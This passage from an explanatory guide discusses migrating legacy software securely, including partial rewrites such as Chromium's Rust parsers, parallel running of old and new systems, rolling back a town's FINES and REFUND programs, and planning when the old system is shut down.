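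Replacing a system piece by piece works well if some parts face much more danger than others and have clear boundaries. Parts that read data from untrusted sources should usually come first. Chromium's developers have replaced its readers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. According to Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026), Google added a Rust component to the modem's old C and C++ software instead of rewriting it all, after its researchers showed they could take over Pixel phones' modems across the internet. A few dangerous parts may contain most of the risk, so replacing only those parts can bring much of the benefit of a full migration while leaving well-tested code alone.

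Replacing everything at once is reasonable for a small program, or for one whose parts are so interdependent that temporary connections between old and new would be harder to secure than the new program. Bun's team ported everything at once, but it had a very large test suite that ran on both versions. An owner without such tests has a much weaker case for doing the same. Any owner should also be able to explain why the existing platform can't be kept, because a wish for newer code doesn't justify the security risk.

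### Running both systems and switching back

An owner should usually keep the old system running for a while, whether replacing it in pieces or all at once. The town could begin by sending the new program copies of real requests while residents still receive the old program's answers. It could then give the new program to a small group of users, and later to everyone, with the old one on standby.

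Switching back to the old version is easy for a program that only reads data, such as FINES, but harder for REFUND, which records payments. If the town switches back after ten days and the old program has no record of the refunds made in that time, residents could claim them again. To prevent this, the new system has to keep sending its records back in a format the old one can read, and the town should rehearse the switch in advance. Once the new program stores something the old one can't represent, such as a refund split between two cards, the town may not be able to switch back without losing data.

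The ability to switch back protects best against failures that people notice, such as wrong amounts or crashes. Security flaws often go unnoticed, so a month of running both systems without visible problems is weak evidence that the new one is secure. The town should use that month to test the new program by attacking it, while few residents depend on it. If someone breaks in, switching back stops further use of the flaw, but it doesn't recover stolen data, and the town must still replace any passwords and keys the attacker could have copied.

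Running both systems in parallel also gives attackers two systems to try. If each had an independent 4% chance of a break-in during a six-month overlap, the chance of at least one break-in would be almost 8%. The old system therefore needs patches and monitoring until the overlap ends, and its standby copy should be unreachable from the internet.

The town should decide in advance what would make it switch back to the old system, who can give that order and when the old system will be shut down. Without a shutdown date, it may still be paying to defend both systems years later. At shutdown, it should delete the old system's accounts and keys, and keep the source code and records offline in case someone needs to find out what a missing line of code used to do.
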